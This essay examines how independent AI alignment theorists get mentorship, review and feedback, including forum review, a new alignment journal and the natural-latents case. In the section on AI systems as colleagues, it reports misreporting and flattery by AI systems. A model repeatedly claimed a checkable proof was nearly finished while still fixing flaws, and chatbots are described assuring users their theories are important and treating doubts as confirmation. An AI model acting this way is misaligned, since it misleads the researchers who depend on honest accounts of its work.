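Written advice helps to some extent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade trying to solve the central problems of alignment, recommends a game of inventing a complete proposal for safe AI and then finding the fundamental reason it fails. Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* suggests playing it five or ten times as often as a newcomer otherwise would. A newcomer who follows this advice can still play badly, for example by deciding that a proposal has failed when it needs only a small repair,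 and without a more experienced player nobody will tell them.

Good mentors are hard to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. One forum commenter suggested finding a good academic supervisor in a neighbouring subject who would let the student work on safety. The student would learn general research habits, but probably not how to judge which alignment problems matter.

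### Knowledge the researcher lacks

After finding the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the theorem another way. They knew that there is always a deterministic latent whose error is no larger than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). The theorem would follow if the error of every stochastic latent were at least some fixed fraction of that minimum. They could not prove this, but thought that someone more comfortable with the inequalities of information theory might be able to.

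A reader explained in a few lines why the error cannot always be at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, with no error, yet all three quantities equal k bits. Even working as a pair, Gillen and Harwood had not thought of this example.

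A researcher whose skills do not fit the plan can also still be useful to a collaborator. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, an engineer who was funded to study the inner workings of neural networks recalls finding that the analysis did not suit them, so they wrote code to speed up their collaborator's research instead. Without a collaborator, they would have had to struggle on or ask the funder for a change of plan.

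People outside the field struggle to arrange this kind of partnership. One software engineer hoping to enter alignment wanted to work with someone who knew more formal mathematics and could help turn ideas into arguments. The engineer doubted that anyone would give a job or grant on that basis, and half suspected that this wish meant wanting somebody else to do the work.

### Lone inventors and teams

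These cases show how isolation can hurt research, but not how often it does. Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming made a much larger comparison in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), judging more than half a million patented inventions by how often later patents cited them. They counted inventions with exceptionally many citations as breakthroughs and those at the bottom of the range as particularly poor outcomes.

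Singh and Fleming found that people working alone were less likely to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a very poor invention, especially if they belonged to no organisation. Earlier research had tended to assume that breakthroughs and failures rise together, so that a lone inventor might fail more often but also succeed more spectacularly.

Their explanation is that collaborators filter out bad ideas before anyone patents them and have more knowledge to combine in new ways. Differences in team members' technical experience accounted for part of the gap, and did more to prevent poor inventions than to produce breakthroughs. In theoretical research, this filtering corresponds to catching errors and dropping bad problems, so losing that help may be the more serious disadvantage of working alone.

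*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (Chan, Mihm and Sosa, 2021) later found an exception. The study compared two kinds of American patent from 1985 to 2009: utility patents, which cover how something works, and design patents, which cover how it looks. Lone inventors were less likely than teams to achieve breakthroughs with utility patents, but had no evident disadvantage with design patents. The researchers suspected this was because a design is hard to divide into separate parts. They tested this among utility patents and found that lone inventors did relatively better when an invention was hard to divide, because teams had to spend more effort on coordination.

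Past collaboration helped lone inventors more than it helped teams, and could put them ahead of teams on inventions that are hard to divide. Chan told Emory Business' *Innovation* (2020) that individuals still need a network of collaborators to bring them useful information. If the same is true of theory, a former MIRI researcher working alone should be in a much better position than a newcomer who has never collaborated.

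How much this applies to agent foundations depends on the stage of the work. Finding the right concepts is hard to divide because each definition affects the others. A proof is easier to divide because another person can check one step, as Gillen and Harwood did, without having invented the whole framework. I therefore expect isolation to harm proofs more than the choice of concepts, although someone working alone may take longer to notice a bad concept.

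Patents are an imperfect stand-in for theory in other ways. Filing one costs money and an examiner has to approve it, so the worst inventions never enter the data, whereas a forum post is free. Nobody assigned inventors to work alone or in teams, so those who worked alone may have differed from those in teams in talent or resources. Citations are as poor a guide to alignment theory here as in the study of life scientists.

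The comparison is also per patent rather than per person. Suppose a lone inventor's patent has a 4% chance of being a breakthrough and a three-person team's has a 6% chance. If every patent takes equally long, three people working separately would average 0.12 breakthroughs in the time the team averages 0.06. They would also produce more bad inventions. The equivalent in alignment research is more bad theoretical work, which somebody in a small field has to spend time sorting through.

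### Reasons to work alone anyway

Some people seem to think better without colleagues. Despite an uncertain first year, Altair felt unusually well suited to independent research, had more ideas than time to investigate them, and found the idea of being given a research problem bizarre. But Altair also wondered whether working alone was a huge mistake. In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn recommends independence for people whose agenda no existing group is pursuing, and gives Wentworth as a very good example, but thinks they should aim to start mentoring others eventually.

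Supervision can also narrow what a researcher is willing to consider. Benson-Tilsen warns that people often spend years building their research around assumptions they took from someone else without questioning them. The engineer in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* agreed to a mentor's decision about a project and found that this reduced their initiative, though they thought they should have been more resilient. Another commenter, judging from about a dozen professors on a list of academics interested in AI risk, guessed that only one or two would happily support a doctoral student doing truly exploratory work.

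Benson-Tilsen proposes that mentors give firm but very abstract advice. A climbing coach, for example, might tell a student to try a wider range of methods without saying where to put each foot. This could pass on some research skill without passing on an agenda, but to find errors like the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, a theorist needs someone who will engage with the details.

Independent researchers can arrange part of this themselves. Altair, who has a lifelong attention problem, pays graduate students minimum wage to sit nearby and do their own work, and spends about a fifth of the time talking problems through with them. Researchers can get more expert criticism through regular calls, visits or a co-author. These all take time to organise, and the contractor who was too embarrassed to talk to people would have found them hardest to arrange when they were most needed.

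### AI systems as colleagues

A researcher can have a chatbot read a draft at any hour, without having to persuade anyone. By 2025 some chatbots were useful for serious mathematics. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on using GPT-5 for a problem that he and a co-author could probably have solved in a week or two. The model's first answer was confident, plausible and wrong. Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and after a few more rounds the model produced something that worked. He compared the process to working with a graduate student or colleague, but he was able to recognise that the first answer was wrong.

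In 2026 AI supplied the proof that Wentworth and Lorell had been missing. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) reports that Lorell spent about a month experimenting with frontier models and obtained a computer-checked proof with the constant C equal to 1771. The failed proof would have given 9, and numerical tests suggest the true value is around 2. Readers using AI soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96.

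AI also proved useful as a critic. One reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error, I(X;Y|D), would be no larger than the stochastic latent's. Another reader got a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let X be a fair coin flip and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. The stochastic latent reveals X with a small probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. Its redundancy error is p × h(q), where h(q) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A deterministic latent that reveals nothing has too large a mediation error. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least h(q), which is at least 1/p times the stochastic latent's, and this ratio grows without limit as p shrinks. The first reader agreed that the stronger theorem was false and began looking at a weaker version.

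This is much like the help Gillen and Harwood got from the reader with the bitstrings, and a lone theorist can now ask a model for it before publishing. The models were less helpful with understanding. Lorell hadn't gone through the new proof carefully and had no idea why the problem was so hard. The models also didn't settle whether the problem deserved the effort, and one person who spent many tokens on it did not think it was particularly important for the wider research agenda.

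Other people had tried the same thing and failed. One of them prompted Anthropic's model Fable for about two weeks, and it reported a similar result. This person then asked for a proof that a computer could check. For a week the model reported that this would take only a couple more sessions, and the person gave up after it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times. If they hadn't asked for a checkable proof, they might have believed the original report.

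Chatbots can also flatter their users. The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) describes people who develop a theory over a long conversation while the chatbot assures them that it is important. Sometimes the chatbot even treats their doubts as a sign that the theory is right. The post is a companion to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (Mills, 2025), which is addressed to people who think a chatbot has become conscious. Both posts draw on individual cases and don't measure how common such cases are. Newer models may flatter more or less than those of 2025.

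Independent theorists have particular reason to worry, because many of eggsyntax's warning signs also describe honest work in agent foundations. These signs include new terminology, ideas combined from several fields, no peer-reviewed publications in the area and puzzlement that nobody is paying attention. Theorists will match several of them whether their concepts are really new or empty, and they can't learn which from a chatbot that praises both.

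Eggsyntax recommends giving the work to a leading model in a fresh account with no memory of earlier conversations, without saying whose work it is. Eggsyntax also recommends deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer. Taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot is risky, because the chatbot may talk the researcher out of it. Consulting several models may not be as good as consulting several colleagues. When one reader had two AI systems check Lorell's proof, another reader pointed out that a model reading AI-written text might fall into the same frame of mind as the model that wrote it.

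The next step in eggsyntax's advice is to make a specific prediction and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Eggsyntax notes that this doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, where people probably need feedback from another source. A computer can check a proof, but deciding whether a definition of "agent" or "goal" captures anything about real AI still takes someone who understands the definition and is willing to say so if it doesn't.

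## How work on the Alignment Forum is reviewed

Independent theorists look for critics mainly on the Alignment Forum. Its team decides who may post there, but nobody assigns reviewers to a post, so readers choose how much of an argument to check.

### What happens to a new post

When a non-member submits a post to the Alignment Forum, it appears immediately on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can keep editing it while it waits in the forum's review queue. The forum tells non-members to expect a decision within three days and, if the post is rejected, at least a one-sentence explanation. Non-members can also publish only on LessWrong and hope that a forum member promotes the post, which the forum's *Welcome and FAQ* allows any member to do.

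Members can post without waiting for review. Becoming a member is hard, because several existing members have to be excited about a candidate's work, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. A moderator who had approved three or four old applications at once said that people usually got in by having their LessWrong comments promoted, attending certain events, or having a name the moderator recognised from good alignment work.

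*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a doctoral student who applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing either time. The student worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and had co-written a post for the forum. A co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator they knew, and the post went up under the co-author's account, but the student could not answer comments on it. In August 2021, the forum's team made submitting easier for non-members, which solved part of the problem.

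Readers vote posts up or down and leave comments. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong keep separate reputation scores, so popularity with LessWrong's general readers does not automatically bring standing on the forum. The FAQ in *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* describes this "distributed rating of quality" as a form of peer review. But voters don't have to give reasons or say how much of the post they read. Shortly before the forum's third birthday, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post, including the authors' own replies.

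Whether a post gets reviewed also depends on when readers see it. One researcher described ignoring the forum for months to avoid distraction, then finding little motivation to comment on a post that was already two months old. This is a particular problem for long proofs, because readers may lose interest before anyone has finished checking them.

Nobody is responsible for checking that a proof is correct, that a definition is used consistently, or that an idea has not already been published. Three days is enough time to decide whether a post belongs on the forum, but probably not to find a flaw like the one in Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents.

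### How a journal compares

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists who have agreed to look for errors, though they may be slow or careless. On a forum, review is left to whoever chooses to do it. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), written by the founders of a new alignment journal, argues that this attracts deep scrutiny to a few papers and leaves all but the most popular work without expert review. A forum can be much faster, though, when the right reader appears. One researcher with experience of conferences and journals said that four months counts as a good turnaround, about twice as long as Gillen and Harwood's objection took to surface. An ordinary referee probably would not have spent as long on the proof as they did.

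Journals have a clearer advantage in making authors compare their work with earlier research. A referee can refuse to recommend a paper until the author has dealt with the relevant literature, whereas the author of a forum post can ignore a commenter who points to it. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that some academics find alignment work sloppy and accuse it of repeating existing research. Some alignment researchers complain in return that academics are slow, too concerned with credentials and reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel think both sides' complaints contain a lot of truth.

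It is less clear whether journals or the forum do more to improve the writing. Good referees suggest better explanations, and a journal author can write for experts without answering every confused comment. But a forum author can fix an unclear paragraph the same afternoon, while a published paper usually stays as it is. The most detailed help with a forum post often comes before it is published, when friends and colleagues comment on a draft in a private Google document, but a newcomer may have nobody to send a draft to.

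Journal review and forum voting are both crude ways to sort papers. A journal publishes the papers it accepts but little of what the referees learned about them. A forum score shows that people liked a post, but not whether they liked its conclusion, its proof or its author. However, votes arrive within hours, and a reader who disagrees with them can read the comments.

The forum is weakest at certifying work to outsiders. When a respected journal accepts a paper, grantmakers and hiring committees know that specialists have read it, even if they can't follow it themselves. This assurance is more useful to independent researchers than to those whose employer's name already offers some, but it is also harder for them to get. One independent researcher wanted academic collaborators who could explain how to get papers into machine learning conferences, because the gap felt too large to cross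 alone. Someone who knew the process replied that doctoral students spend much of their first year or two learning it.

### Shimi's proposal

In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers, argued that the field should have its own journal. He thought the big machine learning conferences gave useful reviews, but probably not about alignment, and that some of the field's best-known work, such as logical induction, was hard to publish there. He wrote that posts on the forum rarely got feedback as deep as peer review. The only real review he saw from people who knew the subject was in private documents, so other readers could not learn from it and researchers without connections could not get it.

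Shimi wanted the journal's editors to include one person from each large lab and some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of alignment. Authors would have to explain why their work was useful for aligning AI and write a separate document about any danger in publishing it. The journal would be free to read and would publish signed reviews next to the papers.

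Shimi did not think anonymity was realistic in such a small field. In the laboratory where he did his doctorate, people constantly guessed who had written or blocked a paper, and by the end he could identify most of the reviewers who knew enough to examine his work properly. He accepted that named reviewers might be too polite to reject a friend's bad paper, but pointed out that people already criticised each other on the forum under their own names.

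He was also confident that the journal would not create "publish or perish" pressure. He argued that this pressure comes from employers and funders, and that none of the big alignment organisations was pushing its staff to publish. This would hold as long as jobs and grants did not depend on getting into the journal.

Several commenters doubted that a journal would do much good. One, who had published a few papers in physics, said that the only useful referee comment they had ever received pointed out a typo in an equation. The rest had been about whether the paper should be accepted, and other physicists seemed to have had the same experience. The physicist softened this view after others said that review sometimes works well, and could imagine putting more effort into reviewing a paper after a personal request than into commenting on a public post. This evidence comes from a handful of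 papers in one field, but it is a useful warning against comparing the forum with an idealized journal.

A second objection was that if a journal mainly certifies quality, it is of little use until people respect it. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers just for appearing in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another thought a new journal should wait until about three committed tenured professors at top universities wanted to be editors and more than 20 great papers a year could not get into leading AI journals. The commenter put the current number at about two, and expected the situation to change within one and a half to three years. Until then, a separate journal might further isolate alignment researchers from the rest of AI.

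There was also reason to think prestige would always come too late. People who care about risks from AI often choose a subject because academia gives no credit for it and so neglects it. By the time a journal has made the subject respectable, they will have moved on to something else.

Another reply distinguished formal review, which is mostly quality control, from feedback. Comments that advance a field are more likely to be suggestions to combine one person's idea with another's, and people make these in documents, in comment threads and over coffee at conferences. A theorist still looking for the right concepts may need such suggestions more than quality control, though quality control is what Wentworth and Lorell's proof needed.

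### Reviewing in public

Shimi also suggested a smaller scheme that the forum could run itself, in which volunteers would sign up as reviewers and an author would spend a token to request a review. The reviewer would earn a token by summarising the post, explaining its strengths and problems, and proposing new ideas. Newcomers could get their first tokens by writing a clear explanation of someone else's work. One sceptic of the journal was willing to try this, since it would at least give new researchers some public feedback.

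The forum's main experiment with public review used LessWrong's existing annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. In an early round, Wentworth reviewed a paper by Alex Turner, and Shimi called the review the most useful feedback he had recently seen on the forum. When the posts of 2021 came up, Habryka asked alignment researchers to use the event to try out better reviewing in their field. Users nominated 88 alignment posts, and forum members picked ten for close attention through a preliminary vote. Habryka had found that writing such a review gave him ideas for new directions to work on, and he hoped others would join in.

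Habryka had not wanted to build anything more official, partly because it is hard to set common standards in a preparadigmatic field. The trial was also of limited use to independent researchers, because a theorist on a six-month grant would have spent the money and applied for the next grant long before the review began. One participant thought detailed criticism is most useful soon after publication and that a verdict on the whole approach can wait two years.

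Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, expected little from the exercise. He thought commenters on LessWrong and the forum were not very good at engaging with the details of a post, and he predicted that reviewers would mostly return to old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Academic referees usually spend less time on that question because their field has already agreed which problems matter. Alignment researchers have not agreed on this, so disputes about a project's importance can leave less time for checking whether its arguments are valid.

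Shah also doubted that review could cure confused thinking, since the reviewers would have to think more clearly than the authors. Another commenter replied that reviewers only have to make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated his point but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems. To see why different mistakes help, suppose an author finds 90% of the errors in a draft, and a weaker reviewer would find only half. If they overlook errors independently, the reviewer still cuts the share that survives from 10% to 5%. If the reviewer learned the subject from the author's posts and has the same blind spots, almost all of the 10% may survive. This suggests why Shimi's rule about an outside reviewer was a good idea, provided that the outsider can follow the work.

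Another difficulty was the amount of work involved. Shah already gave feedback on papers privately and guessed that making it public would take about ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He had written several technical reviews as forum comments over the previous six months or so, and thought they were probably of little value to anyone except the authors. If he was right, volunteers had little reason to write more. One person in the discussion was already considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews and return the first ones within two weeks.

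### The Proceedings of ILIAD

ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, was the first real test of a separate venue. About 120 people attended its first meeting, held in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organisers decided to publish a set of papers from it, although several people had warned them it would be an enormous amount of work.

The ILIAD organisers released nine workshop papers in April 2025. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that publication took more than eight months, when the organisers thought two should be the maximum. They had asked each author who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. It was hard to apply a consistent standard, and everyone running the project had more important things to do. The organisers had worried that too few people would submit papers, but enough did. They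 were also happy with the quality of the papers, though they were judging a collection they had chosen themselves.

Random assignment was worse than the forum at finding errors quickly. It gave every paper a reader, which the forum cannot guarantee, but it lost the forum's main strength, which is that people read a post closely because they want to.

For the second issue, from the August 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers tried to get both. They planned to post submissions publicly, so that anyone could review them, and to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. Reviewers would be anonymous at first and discuss the paper in private with the author and editor. One of them would get another $100 or so to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper for people deciding whether to read it. Each paper would cost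 about $850, including the abstract, given an average of two and a half reviews at $300 each.

The abstracts were the best result. Abram Demski contributed a paper on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. The paper gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained the two main theorems in plain terms and recommended the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. He also warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions, that mathematicians may find the proofs anticlimactic, and that the framework assumes copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. A grantmaker could learn more from Herrmann's assessment than from the paper's score on a forum.

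In another abstract, an anonymous reviewer related a paper to earlier work, something academics say alignment researchers fail to do. The paper, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, shows when very wide neural networks with random weights behave almost like random functions. The reviewer called it a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results and explained which earlier conjecture it built on. The reviewer of a third paper, Aryeh Brill's model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow, found too much algebra and too little intuition, and noted that the paper never explained why general abilities appear so suddenly above a certain size.

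The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to fight over these abstracts, but there was very little conflict. First reports arrived promptly. Replies after the conference were slower, perhaps because the deadline had passed or because the payment was only for the report. The second issue does not show whether money improves reviewing. When the organisers described it in *An Alignment Journal*, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme. The organisers also picked the three abstracts to illustrate the idea, so the others may be less informative.

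### The Alignment Journal

The new journal grew out of this experiment. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. According to *The Alignment Journal* (2026), eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, including Vanessa Kosoy and professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. This is close to the kind of board that Shimi's critic had wanted to wait for. The advisers include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

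The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem, an impossibility proof or a precise enough conceptual argument would qualify. They also ask for more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure. Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples are the kind of result they want. People would have a better reason to work through somebody else's proof if the result counted as a journal publication rather than a forum post or comment.

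To be accepted, a paper has to be correct, improve the understanding of intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It does not have to be strictly new, so a good synthesis of existing ideas can pass. But the editors will reject surveys that lack deep synthesis and research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, usually before review. This excludes much of what independent theorists write while they are still defining their problem.

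Speculative philosophy will probably also be hard to publish in the journal. Someone asked whether it would take work that was unclear even to its author but aimed at the most important questions. Riedel replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could damage it early on, but added that a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless. Deciding which work matters will be harder than checking a proof, and theorists with half-formed concepts will probably still depend on the forum and on friends.

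Paid review is the most unusual feature. The editors expect to pay between $500 and $2,000 for most reviews, and have given one possible formula:

- $100 plus $20 per page, doubled if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Such fees would help a theorist between grants, but editors might favour friends, reviewers might quarrel over whose work was excellent, and outsiders might see the fees as a way for researchers to pass philanthropic money around. Some government staff and foreign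 students are not allowed to accept payment.

The journal will normally publish the reviewers' names when it accepts a paper, though they can choose whether to sign the abstract. Reviewers can therefore get credit for good work, but they stay anonymous during the discussion and if the paper is rejected. The editors admit that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. They plan to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. They may buy reports from a specialised AI reviewing service, at $30 to $50 per paper, but would probably withhold them until the human reviewers have written their own.

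Riedel hopes to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, but warned that it would take longer at first. A month would be an eighth of the time the first ILIAD proceedings took, and short enough for a theorist to submit a paper and get an answer within a six-month grant. In late summer 2026 the editors were only starting to invite selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal did not yet have turnaround times to compare with its target, or a record of how unaffiliated authors fare.

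Its rules do not put independent researchers at an obvious disadvantage. The editors plan to charge no fees and to accept authors with any affiliation or none. However, every submission must be on a recognised preprint server such as arXiv, so a forum post alone is not enough. One reader proposed requiring a deposit from independent researchers only, which reviewers could keep if the paper was worthless AI-generated text. Riedel pointed instead to *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fee of about $700 for anyone who asks. It has apparently not been flooded with bad papers, because editors reject them before review.

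If the journal succeeds, it may bring back the pressure to publish that Shimi thought alignment could avoid. He assumed that grants would not depend on publishing there, but one of the editors' stated aims is to make the best research legible to funders. Grantmakers who now rely on trusted references would have good reason to look for an accepted paper as well. That would help theorists who have no contacts, but a theorist two years into an unfinished proof would also have to explain the lack of a paper when applying to renew a grant.

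## How progress is judged when theories cannot yet be tested

A reviewer can find a mistake in a proof, but funders also want to know whether the research brings safe AI closer. In agent foundations nobody can check this directly, because the theories are mostly about AI systems that don't exist yet. Theorists and funders must rely on partial evidence, and its quality depends on what the theorist has produced.

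### What a theorist can produce

A theorist can produce a theorem, a definition, a new way to frame a problem, or a prediction about real systems. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Output | What counts as success | Who can check it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Anyone who knows the mathematics, or a proof-checking program | Days to months |
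| Definition | It fits the clear cases, leaves out the wrong ones and leads to useful theorems | People who understand both the definition and the idea behind it | Months to years |
| Reframed problem | Other researchers use it to solve things they could not solve before | The rest of the field | Years |
| Prediction about real systems | An experiment agrees, and would probably have gone differently if the theory were wrong | Anyone with a suitable system | Weeks, once a suitable system exists |

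Theorems are the easiest to judge, but a correct theorem based on a poor definition may be useless. If a theorist defines an agent as anything that acts to keep some quantity steady, then thermostats count as agents. A theorem about all agents must then hold for thermostats, so it can't depend on anything that makes an advanced AI dangerous, such as the ability to plan.

Reframings take the longest to judge. Theorists such as Gillen still find Garrabrant and Demski's account of embedded agency useful, but this doesn't show that the account will help anyone build a safe AI.

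A theorist may already be applying for a renewal six months into a grant, and by then a theorem is often the only output that anyone has had time to check.

### Natural latents as a test case

Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents includes all four kinds of output and has done much better on some checks than others.

The main theorem in *Natural Latents* is about translation between minds. In its setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X and Y, but each explains the connection between X and Y with a different hidden variable. Each variable must explain the connection completely, so that anyone who knows its value can learn nothing more about Y from X. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her variable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when X alone and Y alone each determine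 the value of her variable.

The guarantee holds if X and Y each determine Alice's variable. Its value is then part of the information that X and Y share, all of which has to go through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines it too. Alice needs both conditions. The rules allow Bob to use X as his hidden variable, because someone who already knows X can't learn anything more about Y by looking at X again. X must then determine Alice's variable for the guarantee to hold. Bob could also use Y, so Y must determine it as well.

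The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. That majority is Alice's variable, and the coin's bias is Bob's. By the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority that remains once the bias is known is at most the error in Bob's explanation plus twice the 0.058 bits. The two batches are independent given the bias, so Bob's error is zero and the limit is about 0.12 bits.

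The mistake that Gillen and Harwood found in the August 2025 proof did not affect this theorem, but without that proof nobody knew how often the theorem would apply. In a note published with *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call their earlier paper for the ILIAD proceedings mediocre. It used stochastic latents, and every guarantee came with an awkward caveat. They switched to deterministic latents, which gave a cleaner theorem, because they thought the August proof had shown that they would lose no generality.

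The faulty step shrank two probability distributions and ignored a term that was supposed to shrink to zero. But the term depends on the ratio between the distributions, which stays the same when both shrink together. Wentworth and Lorell had seen cases much like Gillen and Harwood's in numerical experiments, but took them for numerical errors. One of the pair who found the flaw at first made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for a bug. Theorists can therefore test some of their claims on small examples long before they have an AI system to try them on, but they need to take unexpected results seriously.

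The definition of a natural latent has also passed some checks. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and chunks that are far apart share almost no other information. So temperature is approximately a natural latent, which is reassuring because physicists already use it. However, Wentworth and Lorell present this example informally and don't calculate the errors.

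They have also had doubts about how to measure those errors. A proof can show that an error is small, but researchers still have to judge whether it is the error they care about. After learning of the flaw, they considered changing the measure, and Lorell (2025) proved a version of the failed step for a different measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Gillen and Harwood weren't sure the change was necessary. A week of searching had turned up no case in which the best deterministic latent had more than about twice the error of the stochastic one, so they expected that someone could still prove the original theorem.

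A more serious limitation is that Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell found that if the predictions differ even slightly, Alice's and Bob's natural latents are not guaranteed to be similarly close. One of the main reasons for developing the theory was to translate between a person's concepts and an AI's, but the two will rarely make exactly the same predictions.

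It is too early to say whether natural latents are a successful reframing. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) describes them as a foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, on the question of why different minds form the same concepts. By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell were mainly looking for the next foothold. They still wanted to know how a mind represents the information that natural latents pick out, what laws connect the resulting quantities, and how to get from a summary such as temperature back to a realistic arrangement of molecules.

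Few people can confirm that the framing helps. Arb Research's page on *Natural abstractions*, the wider research area, lists four names, including Wentworth and Lorell. A commenter on *The Plan*, who had not followed the research in detail since summer 2024, doubted that natural latents were much progress. The commenter thought that Wentworth had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and that the theory lumps together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree".

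Another reader had begun to worry that the published results were only strengthening the foundations. When Wentworth and Lorell posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, this reader congratulated them and took the proof as evidence that deeper progress was possible. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in this same proof. Even someone who follows an agenda closely may judge its progress by a result that nobody has checked yet.

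Natural latents have done worst as a source of predictions about real AI. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that changed natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped these latents would correspond to things people recognise in a picture, and tried the quickest method at each step. This did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure and came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

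An earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits had seemed to go quite well. Wentworth later said that it had succeeded to about the same degree as the image editor, but that the standard had risen. At first it was enough to move anything in a natural way, but with the image editor they wanted to move one person's head. If researchers don't set a standard beforehand, they can judge results of the same quality to be progress at first and failure later.

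Wentworth had recognised this danger in 2022, when theory was advancing faster than expected and practice slightly slower, and called this a potential red flag for theory losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. Wentworth is more concerned that findings about today's networks won't be relevant to future ones, and so prefers to check the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. That is a reasonable way to test a theory of concepts in general, but it can't show that a particular AI has the concepts the theory predicts.

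### What became of 23 early grants

Judging whether grants to individuals pay off requires comparing many projects, most of which won't have had as much scrutiny as natural latents. Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to do this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covered the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and compared the outcome with what one might have expected from the grant. Sempere mostly did not contact the grantees, and aimed to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. Sempere left five more grants, worth $195,000, out of the results because of a possible conflict of interest.

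| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, if the six with very little information are counted as failures. The success rate rises to 65% (11 of 17) if those six are left out, and to 74% (17 of 23) if all six are assumed to have succeeded. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 74%, even if Sempere judged the other 17 grants correctly.

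Sempere found very little information about six grants and judged another six disappointing. Finding out what happened to the first six could therefore change the success rate by as much as reversing every negative verdict in the table. The uncertainty is greater when measured by money, because those six grants were larger than average. Between 41% and 76% of the money went to projects that met expectations. Including the five grants that Sempere did not evaluate would widen the range for the share of grants that met expectations to between 39% and 79%.

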